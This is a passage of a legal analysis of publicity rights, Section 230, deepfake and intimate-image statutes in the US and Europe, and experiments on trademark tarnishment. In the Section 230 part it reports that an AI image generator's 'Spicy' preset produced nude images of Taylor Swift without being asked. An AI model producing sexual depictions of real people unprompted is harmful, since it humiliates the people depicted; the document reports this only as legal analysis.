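The First Amendment gives relatively little protection to advertisers and more to artists. Courts have had to decide when an artist may sell a picture of a celebrity without permission. In *Comedy III*, Gary Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold copies on prints and T-shirts. The company that held the comedians' rights sued under a related statute that protects dead celebrities.

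Mosk agreed that the drawing was expression and that selling it did not reduce its constitutional protection. Saderup still lost, and had to pay $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in legal fees. The court applied a transformative use test, which depends on whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". In close cases, a court may also consider whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup was skilful, but he had made a conventional portrait, and people bought it because they liked the Stooges.

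The next case, the Supreme Court of California's *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), concerned a much nastier depiction. A DC comic book had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into Johnny and Edgar Autumn, half-human villains whose father was a worm monster and whom the heroes eventually shot. The brothers complained that it showed them as "vile, depraved, stupid, cowardly, subhuman individuals". They lost the publicity claim because fans who wanted a picture of the Winters would not buy the comic's distorted drawings instead, so the comic did little harm to the market that the right protects. Their claims for defamation and invasion of privacy had also failed, according to the Daily Journal's *Panel Remands Brothers Comic Book Case for Trial* (2002). A grotesque caricature therefore carries less legal risk than a respectful portrait.

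Courts gave less protection to realistic video games. Electronic Arts (EA) sold college football games in which each real player had a digital double with the same build, hair colour, home state and, usually, shirt number. Samuel Keller, a former Arizona State quarterback, sued in California, and Ryan Hart, who had played for Rutgers, sued in New Jersey. EA lost both appeals in 2013. In Keller's case, Judge Bybee held that the game "literally recreates Keller in the very setting in which he has achieved renown". He also declined to apply the *Rogers* test from trademark law, because it protects consumers from confusion, whereas the right of publicity protects the celebrity.

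An AI provider might repeat two arguments made in EA's favor. EA said that users could alter the players, but the Third Circuit gave this little weight in *Hart v. EA* (2013) because the game's appeal lay in playing as real athletes. Judge Thomas, dissenting in Keller's case, stressed the number of players and how little each one mattered to sales. Judge Bybee answered that EA had chosen to copy them all and could not "hide behind the numerosity of its potential offenses". But a developer that trains on billions of captioned pictures has made a less specific choice than EA, which built each likeness on purpose with the help of questionnaires to team equipment managers.

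The older cases support both sides in a dispute over a photorealistic fake of an actress in an invented sex scene. In her favour, *Hart* establishes that putting someone's appearance into digital form is not transformative in itself. A California court also ruled for the band No Doubt in a case about the game *Band Hero*, although players could make the digital band members perform in outer space. But that court and the courts in the football cases relied on the games showing celebrities doing what had made them famous, which counts against the actress because she is not known for pornography.

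The maker of the fake could also cite a footnote in a 2001 Ninth Circuit decision about *Los Angeles Magazine*, which had put Dustin Hoffman's head, from a still of the film *Tootsie*, on a different body in newer clothes. The court ruled for the magazine on other grounds but remarked in the footnote that the picture contained "significant transformative elements", because a new body had replaced Hoffman's. The remark is a poor guide to pornographic fakes, though taken literally it would help anyone who puts a famous face on a pornographic body. It did not decide the appeal, and people buy a fake nude of an actress because it depicts her. If buyers' motives matter, as they did in Saderup's case, the seller should lose.

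### Films, news and politics

Films and television dramas have strong protection even when they are realistic, and the people they portray cannot veto the portrayal. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued FX Networks over *Feud*, a 2017 drama series in which another actress played her. FX had not asked or paid her. A California appeals court rejected her claims in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). It doubted that portraying someone in a drama counts as using their likeness in a product, and held that the First Amendment protected the series in any case. A producer who generated de Havilland's own face would have a harder case, because that would be closer to EA's depiction of football players, but the surrounding story would still count in the producer's favour.

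Section 3344 also has its own exemptions for using a likeness without consent in connection with news, public affairs, a sports broadcast or "any political campaign". The last exemption is broad enough to cover a campaign that fakes an actor's endorsement, though newer election statutes may restrict this. Advertising around a news story does not make the story commercial unless the likeness is directly connected with the advertising. The common-law claim has a separate defence for matters of public interest.

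New York's courts read "advertising" and "trade" narrowly for similar reasons, with an exception for fiction presented as fact. In 1967 the state's highest court let the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn block a biography full of invented scenes and dialogue. That precedent might help the victim of a fake documentary but would not help much against an obvious joke.

### Section 230 and the company behind the picture

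Even a valid claim may fail against the website or AI company involved. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", but whether that phrase includes state publicity law depends on where the plaintiff sues.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites with stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit read Section 230's exception for intellectual property law as covering only federal law. It reasoned that exposing websites to widely varying state laws would defeat Congress's purpose.

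The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, had found a security-camera picture of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority held that the exception covers state law as well, and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute qualifies because it protects the commercial value of an identity. *Hepp* seems the better reading of the text, because Congress wrote "Federal" into the neighbouring exception for criminal law and left it out of this one. But *CCBill* still binds federal courts in California.

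In both cases, someone else had supplied the pictures. Image generators raise the separate question of whether the provider is itself an author of the output, because the model produces every pixel from a prompt that may be only a dozen words long. Section 230 applies only to information from "another" content provider, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

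The most useful precedent is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a site loses its section 230 immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. When a prompt asks for a nude celebrity and describes the whole scene, the provider can reasonably argue that it offers a neutral tool and that the user is responsible for the nudity. That argument is weak for Grok Imagine's "Spicy" preset, which undressed Taylor Swift even though the reporter using it had not asked for nudity. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what section 230 protects. His comment was not a ruling, but the statute's wording supports his view.

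A provider's two main defences are also hard to combine. Under section 230, it has to argue that the picture is the user's work. Under the *Comedy III* test, it has to point to creative expression beyond the likeness, and Mosk asked whether the work had become "primarily the defendant's own expression". The provider could rely on the user's creativity for both defences, but a short prompt such as "Scarlett Johansson walks the red carpet" shows very little creativity.

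### An actor and a senator

Suppose Mara Quill stars in action films and appears in perfume advertisements, and Tom Dunmore is a sitting US senator who has never endorsed a product. Both live in California. A user generates three photorealistic pictures of each of them, one in a sexual scene, one shooting into a crowd, and one speaking at a rally for a presidential candidate. The table shows the likely result under publicity law alone.

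| Picture | User posts it, with nothing for sale | User sells prints | Provider charges for image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill, sexual | Claim likely fails | Good claim, but the seller will plead transformative use | Uncertain; better if the provider added the nudity |
| Quill, violent | Claim very likely fails | Good claim | Uncertain |
| Quill, political | Claim very likely fails | Uncertain | Weak |
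| Dunmore, sexual | Claim likely fails | Uncertain | Uncertain; better if the provider added the nudity |
| Dunmore, violent | Claim very likely fails | Weak | Weak |
| Dunmore, political | Claim very likely fails | Weak | Weak |

A user who posts the pictures for free has not used anyone's likeness on a product or in an advertisement, so section 3344 does not apply. Quill could sue under the common law, arguing that the user gained attention and that the advantage need not be commercial. The user would probably win by arguing that the post is protected speech.

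Selling prints strengthens Quill's claim most for the violent picture, because that picture shows her firing guns, which she is famous for doing on screen, much as Keller was shown playing football. The sexual picture is probably more hurtful, but the seller has a better defence because it shows her doing something she isn't known for. Dunmore's claim is weaker than Quill's because a picture of a senator at a rally, or committing a massacre, looks like political comment.

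In 2004, Arnold Schwarzenegger's production company sued the maker of a bobblehead doll that showed him with an assault rifle. He was both an actor and the governor of California at the time. The parties settled, and the manufacturer agreed to remove the gun, so no court decided which side was right.

If a gun shop used any of the six pictures in an advertisement, Quill and Dunmore would both have strong claims. Dunmore had never sold an endorsement, but that would not weaken his claim, because Waits won his case despite refusing to sell endorsements. Quill could recover roughly what she charges for an advertisement. Dunmore might get little more than the $750 minimum, his share of the shop's profits and his legal fees.

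Quill would have a harder case against the provider. She would argue that it sells a product with her likeness in it. Mosk described Saderup's prints and shirts as "tangible personal property", which a digital image is not. But EA did not dispute that Keller had stated a claim over a video game. Quill would also have to show that the provider knowingly used her likeness, which is difficult if the system produces millions of pictures that nobody at the company looks at. A written complaint from her would help, as would an advertisement or sample gallery with her face in it, which would make the provider an ordinary advertiser.

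New York law gives a provider another argument, because section 51 does not stop anyone from selling material that contains a person's likeness to a customer who will use it lawfully. A provider could argue that this covers selling a picture to a user who keeps it or posts it as satire. That defence would be much weaker if the provider knew that the customer was making a fake advertisement.

### People without a marketable identity

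Private people can bring publicity claims, but they mostly win when a business has used their identities to sell something. Cordia Beverley, a doctor, sued a New York clinic that had put her photograph, name and title in a promotional calendar without permission. She won $50,000 in compensatory and $25,000 in punitive damages, according to Lexplug's *Beverley v. Choices Women's Medical Center, Inc.* Courts have also let ordinary social-media users sue over advertisements that showed their names to their friends. Quinn Emanuel notes that these plaintiffs did not need to have built the value of their identities through their own talent or effort.

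The right of publicity usually offers no remedy to a student whose classmate generates a nude picture of her. Mundy-Jackson asks what remedy a property right can offer someone whose likeness has no commercial value, and nobody would have paid to license this student's face. The classmate is also not selling anything, so the student cannot show the commercial use that would entitle her to California's $750 in statutory damages.

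The traditional right does little for several other groups. Midler's rule protects voices that are "widely known", so it may not cover a narrator whose voice listeners could not identify. Protection for a dead person's relatives depends on where the person lived, since only about 25 states continue the right after death. Politicians are famous but seldom have a business that trades on their fame, and the exemptions for public affairs and campaigns cover the kind of speech that targets them.

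Defamation law fills part of the gap because it protects reputation whether or not the defendant made money. The student could sue a classmate who passed the picture off as genuine, and as a private person she would only have to prove that the classmate was negligent about whether it was false. Quill and Dunmore, as public figures, would have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Actual malice is easier than usual to prove against the person who wrote the prompt, since they know the scene never happened, but it is hard to prove against people who share the picture believing it is real.

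False light, a privacy claim, covers publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, even if it does not damage their reputation. The claim fits fake sexual pictures well, but the defendant must generally have spread the picture widely, and some states, including New York, do not recognize the claim. De Havilland's false-light claim failed partly because she could not show that FX had acted with actual malice.

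Defamation and false light both depend on falsehood. If the classmate labels the picture "AI", or everyone who sees it knows it is fake, it may not be a false statement of fact, however humiliating it is. If he never shows it to anyone, neither claim applies. Because neither is an intellectual property claim, a website can invoke section 230 against them in Philadelphia as well as in California. Hepp could sue Facebook because her face had commercial value, but the student could probably sue only the classmate, unless a newer intimate-image statute gives her a claim against the site.

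## Newer laws on digital replicas, intimate images and election deepfakes

The right of publicity does little to help a student whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of her. Since about 2019, legislators have written laws for cases like hers, and for actors and election candidates. Most of these laws don't require the person depicted to be famous or the use to be commercial. They cover digital replicas (realistic computer-generated versions of a real person's face or voice), sexual images and political deception. All of them protect people, not brands, so they give McDonald's no new claim over an image of an armed Ronald McDonald.

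### State laws on replicas

Tennessee passed the first broad replica law, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in March 2024. It took effect that July and lets a person sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not consent. The law protects people who are not famous and applies even when the defendant is not selling or advertising anything. Its definition of "voice" includes a simulation, which avoids the problem Bette Midler had with California's statute.

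The Act also makes a company liable if it distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. That description fits a model trained to sing like one particular star, but almost certainly not a general image generator, which has too many other uses. Nudify apps are a harder case, because they exist to make fake nude images of people who haven't agreed to it but are not aimed at anyone in particular.

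News, criticism, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, so a court may have to settle a constitutional question before applying the exemption. A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, actual damages and the defendant's profits, and a violation is also a misdemeanour. There is no general minimum award, so someone with no lost earnings may win an order to take the picture down but very little money.

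California's replica laws are narrower. One, in force since January 2025, forbids using a dead celebrity's digital replica in a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent, and sets damages at $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. Satire, news, documentaries and biographical works are exempt. Under the other, a contract clause that lets a studio replace an actor's work with a replica is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation.

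New York has a similar contract rule and a 2020 law on dead performers. That law originally applied only if the public was likely to think the heirs had agreed, and a clear disclaimer was enough to defeat the claim. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that strengthened the consent requirement. These laws regulate studios' dealings with actors and estates, so they do not protect a living actress when a stranger puts her face into a violent scene and posts it for free.

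### Denmark's likeness right

Denmark has taken the idea furthest in Europe by writing it into copyright law. The government's first published draft would have required consent before anyone made a realistic digital imitation of a person available to the public. The draft covered all natural persons, including foreigners. Protection would last for 50 years after death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

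The draft exempted caricature, satire, parody and social criticism. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), the exemption would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure might therefore not be exempt, even if its maker called it satire.

The Danish proposal mainly targets the platforms where imitations appear. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of illegal content has to act on it or risk losing its protection from liability. The proposal would make an unauthorised imitation illegal content, so the person depicted would have a legal basis for requesting its removal without suing. It would not make the developer of an image model liable merely because the model can imitate people.

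The Danish government had planned for its deepfake law to take effect in July 2026 but introduced the bill only in October, when culture minister Zenia Stampe hoped it would start at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Stampe had a personal interest because someone had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. In early December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) already described a "new deepfake regime", though the date Stampe hoped for was still weeks away.

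Cyprus has already adopted a comparable right. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* predicts that it will matter mostly against commercial exploitation, where it works as a special publicity right for deepfakes. For fakes shared without profit, the article suggests data-protection law may be the more natural remedy.

### The NO FAKES Act

The US Congress has been considering a national right over digital replicas since 2023. Members of both parties introduced the fourth and current version of the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act, in May 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. Its sponsors then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected on 30 September and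 again on 17 November.

Four days after the second objection, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, urged Congress in a New York Times essay to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill had not become law by early December. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the committee's substitute text, would give every "human being, living or dead" a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A replica must be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person, so a cartoon would not count. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it during their lifetime. After death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it five years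 at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, as long as they kept using the likeness publicly.

Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable, but generating one and keeping it private would not break the law. Labelling the picture as AI-generated would be no defence, although such a label can defeat a defamation claim.

#### What the bill would mean for toolmakers

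The bill covers a product or service only if it is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A safe harbour protects all other toolmakers, including makers of general AI tools, from direct and secondary liability for replicas that other people publish.

Under that test, the maker of an app advertised as a Taylor Swift voice cloner would risk liability. The provider of Grok Imagine probably would not, since its "Spicy" preset was not built for any one person. Even the maker of a nudify app could argue that it undresses anyone whose photo the user uploads and is not aimed at a specific individual. The argument is unattractive, but it follows quite naturally from the bill's wording. A provider that itself posted the finished picture on a public feed would have a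 weaker defence, because publishing a replica is a separate violation from supplying a tool.

#### Notice, counter-notice and damages

The bill applies a notice system borrowed from copyright law to websites that host users' uploads. The person depicted sends a notice that identifies the material and states in good faith that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies. The site must remove the material as soon as technologically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads of the same file, which it can recognise by a digital fingerprint. The bill imposes no general duty to monitor what users post.

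An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which must include an address, a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person, and a statement under penalty of perjury. The site passes a copy to the person who complained. It may then restore the material, but not for at least 14 days, and it must take the material down again if the complainant sues. A satirist who works under a pseudonym would therefore have to reveal their identity to the politician they had mocked, and a joke about a debate would return more than two weeks late, if at all.

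An individual would owe damages of at least $5,000 per work, and a site that had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules would owe at least $25,000. A site that had made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Plaintiffs could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total were higher. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented the facts in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000.

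These sums would let the student sue her classmate for a worthwhile amount. The bill also classifies itself as an intellectual property law under section 230, so a website could not use that statute to escape her claim.

#### Exceptions and the argument over speech

The bill exempts news and public affairs coverage in which the replica is relevant, documentaries and biographical works that don't pass themselves off as authentic recordings, and "bona fide" commentary, criticism, satire and parody. None of these exceptions applies to a replica that shows sexually explicit conduct. The bill uses a criminal statute's definition of that term, which covers sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area but does not mention breasts. The topless clips of Taylor Swift might therefore still qualify for the satire exception if someone could show that they satirised something.

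Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democrat in the Senate, says it protects "what makes us us: our voice and our likeness", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). More than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill, and YouTube and TikTok also back it. Marsha Blackburn, the lead Republican, presents the bill as a tool against scams that would plainly be illegal offline.

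Cruz voted for the bill in committee despite concerns about free speech. On the Senate floor, he argued that it might apply to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares on social media, or to satire from sites such as The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

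The free-speech group FIRE makes a more detailed case against the 2025 version in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. FIRE imagines a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing a class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. It argues that the documentary exception does not apply when a recreation looks authentic, that the rule on tools could catch open-source developers, and that the takedown system amounts to a "digital heckler's veto".

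The 2026 text answers part of this. It exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they aren't seeking a commercial advantage, which should protect most teachers. It also limits toolmakers' liability, so it is hard to see how the maker of an ordinary open-source model would be liable. FIRE's point about takedowns is much stronger. A site risks at least $25,000 by leaving a disputed clip up and almost nothing by deleting a lawful one. The bill reduces the damages for a site that reasonably believed the material was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a realistic replica was satire. The Onion would probably win in court, but a site's lawyers might well have its video removed long before a ruling.

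NetChoice, a technology trade group, also objects, correctly, that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. The bill overrides many future state laws, but it preserves replica claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including those under the ELVIS Act, as well as state statutes on sexual and election-related replicas.

### Sexual images

Congress has gone further on sexual images. In a September 2024 speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), Senator Cruz described a high-school pupil who used AI to "nudify" a classmate's photograph and shared the result with the school. The classmate's parents reported the images to the social media company without success. Another senator blocked Cruz's bill that day, but it became law in May 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

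The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* describes the offence as requiring a motive to cause harm. The statute is somewhat broader, because it also covers publication that causes psychological, financial or reputational harm, whatever the motive. The offence excludes images that are a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, for whom separate rules apply.

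Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. The law applies regardless of fame or money, so it covers the student as fully as it covers Taylor Swift.

The Act does not prohibit making a fake nude of an adult without publishing it, and it does not regulate the tools used to make one. A company that sells an image generator but hosts no public feed has no removal duty. The definition of an intimate image includes uncovered genitals and female nipples, which covers the Swift videos. It does not include underwear, so the clip of Scarlett Johansson lifting her dress would probably be lawful.

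The removal system is also open to abuse, because the Act gives uploaders no counter-notice process and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. He was presumably joking, but a platform with two days to decide may well remove a crude political cartoon that is not an intimate image.

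A victim cannot sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in January 2026, would let her claim $150,000 from anyone who knowingly shared a sexual forgery of her or made one intending to share it. The amount rises to $250,000 if the forgery is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill had not become law by the end of September, when Cruz called his TAKE IT DOWN Act the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted, according to Raw Story.

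Some states already let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. New York has done so since 2021, and a disclaimer on the image is no defence there. California has had a similar law since 2020 and expanded it in 2026 to cover businesses that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate, such as a web host that keeps serving one after receiving evidence of what it does. A malicious violation can cost up to $250,000.

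#### Bans on nudification tools

European governments have been more willing to regulate the tools themselves. In the United Kingdom, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent became a specific offence in January 2024, and creating one became an offence in February 2026. British law treats images of people wearing only underwear as intimate, so it covers images that American law does not. In December 2025 the government announced a ban on creating or supplying nudification tools, which it added to its crime and policing legislation. The ban covers tools designed for nudification, so the provider of a general-purpose generator would have much the same defence as in Tennessee.

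The European Union first addressed synthetic images through transparency. The AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence, requires machine-readable marks on them, but marking a nude image does not prevent its creation. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with a compliance date of 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that companies market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. Fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

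The second part of that European ban is the most important rule in this field for providers, because the lack of a reasonable output filter can itself be a violation. The American and British tests depend on what a tool is for, so a company with a general-purpose product can pass them without any output filter.

Courts have not yet tested most of these laws against free-speech objections. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld statutes against sharing real intimate photographs, largely because the photographs reveal something private. A fake reveals nothing about the victim's body, so a prosecutor would need to rely on the humiliation it causes or on the victim's interest in controlling how they are depicted sexually. Such an argument seems likely to succeed against a realistic fake nude of a student. It would be less certain to succeed against a crude sexual satire of a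 president, though the satirist could usually make the point without a realistic forgery.

### Election deepfakes

Lawmakers have had much less success with political images. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name Mr Reagan, released a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such manipulation should be illegal and signed two laws in September. Kohls sued at once, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later joined the litigation.

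One law, AB 2839, prohibited the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before a vote. It covered fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if this was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received the content could sue for an injunction and damages. The law allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls said such a label would have filled his screen.

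In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck the law down under the First Amendment in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. False political speech doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and California had less restrictive options, including counter-speech and existing defamation law. The law also applied only to fakes that hurt a candidate, so flattering ones remained legal. Ramsey makes the same objection to trademark tarnishment.

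The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down too, holding that section 230 barred the requirement. Neither law covered the companies whose models made the fakes. California still requires political committees to disclose AI-generated material in their advertisements, under a separate statute that Kohls had not challenged.

Minnesota's law is harsher but narrower. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. A first offence can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a candidate who breaks the law can lose their nomination or office.

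Kohls also sued over Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. A federal judge refused to block the law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed, because Franson had waited too long to seek an urgent order and Kohls's videos, which he labels as parody, probably fell outside the statute. Neither court ruled that the law is constitutional. X filed its own challenge in April 2025, arguing that the threat of prosecution will push platforms to remove lawful political speech and that section 230 bars the law. Minnesota has a better case than California had, because its statute does not cover obvious jokes, but prosecutors must still judge the truth of campaign speech in the weeks before a vote.

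### Comparing the contexts

The table shows how these rules apply in the United States when someone posts a realistic AI picture without selling anything. Tarnishment and publicity claims usually fail in that situation.

| Picture | Newer rules in force | What NO FAKES would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nude or sexual, of any real person | Federal crime and 48-hour removal; civil claims in some states | A federal civil claim, with no satire exception for explicit conduct |
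| Violent, of any real person | Little outside Tennessee | A civil claim and removal on notice, unless an exception applies |
| Political, of a candidate | State laws that are constitutionally doubtful | A civil claim in theory, though most political comment would be exempt |
| Any scene with a brand's mascot | None | Nothing |

Only the sexual picture is covered by a nationwide rule that requires neither commercial use nor a famous subject. Senator Tom Dunmore, the fictional politician from the earlier examples, could demand that a fake nude of him be removed within two days, but he would have no comparable federal right against a fake of him speaking at a rival's rally.

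Legislators have given violent pictures the least attention. No major statute specifically addresses fake pictures of a living person committing a massacre, although many people would rather appear in a fake nude than be mistaken for a murderer. Mara Quill, the invented action star, could sue under the ELVIS Act if someone published such a picture of her in Tennessee, but in California she would still have to rely mainly on defamation.

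## Experiments on whether tarnishing associations cause harm

Tarnishment law assumes that a degrading depiction makes people think less of its subject. Judges have mostly relied on intuition for this, and the Sixth Circuit presumes harm when a seller of sex-related goods evokes a famous mark. Researchers can test the assumption by showing a degrading depiction to only some participants, then comparing what the two groups think of its subject.

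### Pornographic versions of popular films

Buccafusco, Heald and Bu ran the first systematic tests of tarnishment in *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*. They recruited 1,260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants, who thought they were advising cinemas, saw thirty pairs of film posters and said which film in each pair would make more money. Each of the last ten pairs included a target film, such as *Titanic* or *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

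Before reaching those ten pairs, the treatment group saw posters for real pornographic films with titles such as *Bi-Tanic* and *Lord of the G-Strings*. A control group saw the target films' ordinary posters an extra time, to test whether repetition alone had an effect, and a baseline group saw only unrelated films. The treatment group chose the target films more often, not less often as it should have if pornography tarnishes, and no film was chosen significantly less often. The treatment group chose *Harry Potter*, a family title whose owner might especially fear an association with pornography, about eight percentage points more often than the control group did.

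Because the question was about profits, participants may have been guessing at other people's tastes. In a second experiment, 931 people with a more typical spread of political views said which films they would rather see themselves. The treatment group again chose the target films more often than the control group, but only about as often as the baseline group. The pornographic posters therefore caused no visible harm, though it is less clear that they helped.

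The researchers also asked about sequels to six recent films, for which a designer had made pornographic posters, because studios care about future products. The treatment group chose the target sequels slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Among "very socially conservative" participants, the share was 41% in the treatment group, compared with 53% in the baseline group and 47% in the control group. Only the difference from the baseline group was significant. The researchers had also looked for differences by gender, age and attitudes to nudity, and the more subgroups a study examines, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance.

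### Sex, drugs and the devil

In *Trademark Tarnishmyths*, Linford, Sevier and Willis (2023) applied the same method to consumer brands. Their first study analysed the choices of 1,067 Americans. The treatment group saw crude sexual versions of the McDonald's and Titleist logos and drug-themed versions of the Coca-Cola, Reese's and Sour Patch Kids logos, including the "Enjoy Cocaine" design from the 1972 case. Participants later saw each brand's normal logo beside a competitor's and said which one a store should sell.

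The table shows how often participants in both teams' experiments chose the target film or brand.

| Test | Baseline group | Control group (ordinary version earlier) | Treatment group (tarnishing version earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first experiment | 55.2% | 53.3% | 57.6% |
| Films, second experiment | 48.8% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| Sequels | 47.2% | 47.2% | 44.7% |
| Brand logos | None | 54.5% | 60.5% |

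The tarnished logos raised the brands' share by six points, with a margin of error of about three points. The gain was about eight points for the sexual logos and five for the drug-themed ones. The increase was clear among liberals and smaller among conservatives, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Ratings of the brands' strength also rose, from 6.9 to 7.5 out of 10.

These gains may be overstated. In both film experiments, people who saw the same ordinary poster twice chose the film less often than the baseline group did. If people also tire of a repeated logo, part of the six-point gap comes from a decline in the control group. "Strength" is also an ambiguous measure, since a brand may seem stronger because somebody thought it worth mocking. But neither problem makes the result evidence of harm.

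In the second study, Linford and colleagues tested repeated exposure by having 321 people read four short news stories surrounded by banner ads. Some saw ads for "Cannabis Skittles", and others saw satanic ads for Chick-fil-A, a chicken chain with a Christian image. Highly religious participants who saw the satanic ads rated the chicken less tasty, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 among similar people who had not seen them. They did not rate it less wholesome or become less willing to buy it. Conservatives who saw the cannabis ads rated Skittles *more* wholesome, which the researchers could not explain. Because the study involved several measures and subgroups, neither finding is secure without replication.

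Linford and colleagues took this format from an earlier experiment, in which 171 people read news articles carrying zero, one, four or eight ads for a fictitious adult shop called "Chicks Fill A". Ratings of Chick-fil-A fell as the number of ads rose from zero to four, especially among conservatives. Ratings jumped with eight ads, perhaps because participants had guessed the purpose of the study. This is some of the better evidence that repetition matters, but it is not robust.

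Other researchers have found harm. Kruger and Boshoff tested four famous South African brands and found that sexual advertisements strongly damaged attitudes towards them, according to Linford and colleagues. In a study by Linford and Perzanowski, people who learned that an unpopular politician had played a song at a rally said they were less likely to stream or buy it. That is the closest evidence on political associations, though it concerns musicians rather than mascots. Neither Buccafusco's team nor Linford's tested a violent image, so their results provide little evidence about an armed Ronald McDonald.

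### Surveys that courts accept

Trademark owners often bring weaker evidence to court. *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2019) examines the surveys that courts accept as proof of blurring, the loss of a mark's distinctiveness. It does not study tarnishment, but much of its criticism applies there too. When Nike sued Nikepal, a seller of laboratory syringes, it asked Nikepal's current and prospective customers in a telephone survey what came to mind when they heard the name "Nikepal". About 87% mentioned Nike or its products, and the court treated this as evidence of blurring. But the survey showed only that Nikepal's name reminded people of Nike, which might even reinforce the Nike brand.

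Beebe and colleagues then tested whether such a reminder does any damage. They showed some of their 2,012 participants an advertisement for Mercedes or Infiniti toothpaste. These participants began to link the car brand with toothpaste, but on average they linked it no less strongly with cars, wealth or luxury. The only sign of weakening was a fall from 59% to 52% in the share who associated Infiniti with cars "a great deal". In a separate test with 1,009 people, the toothpaste ads did not significantly change how participants ranked the two brands against other cars.

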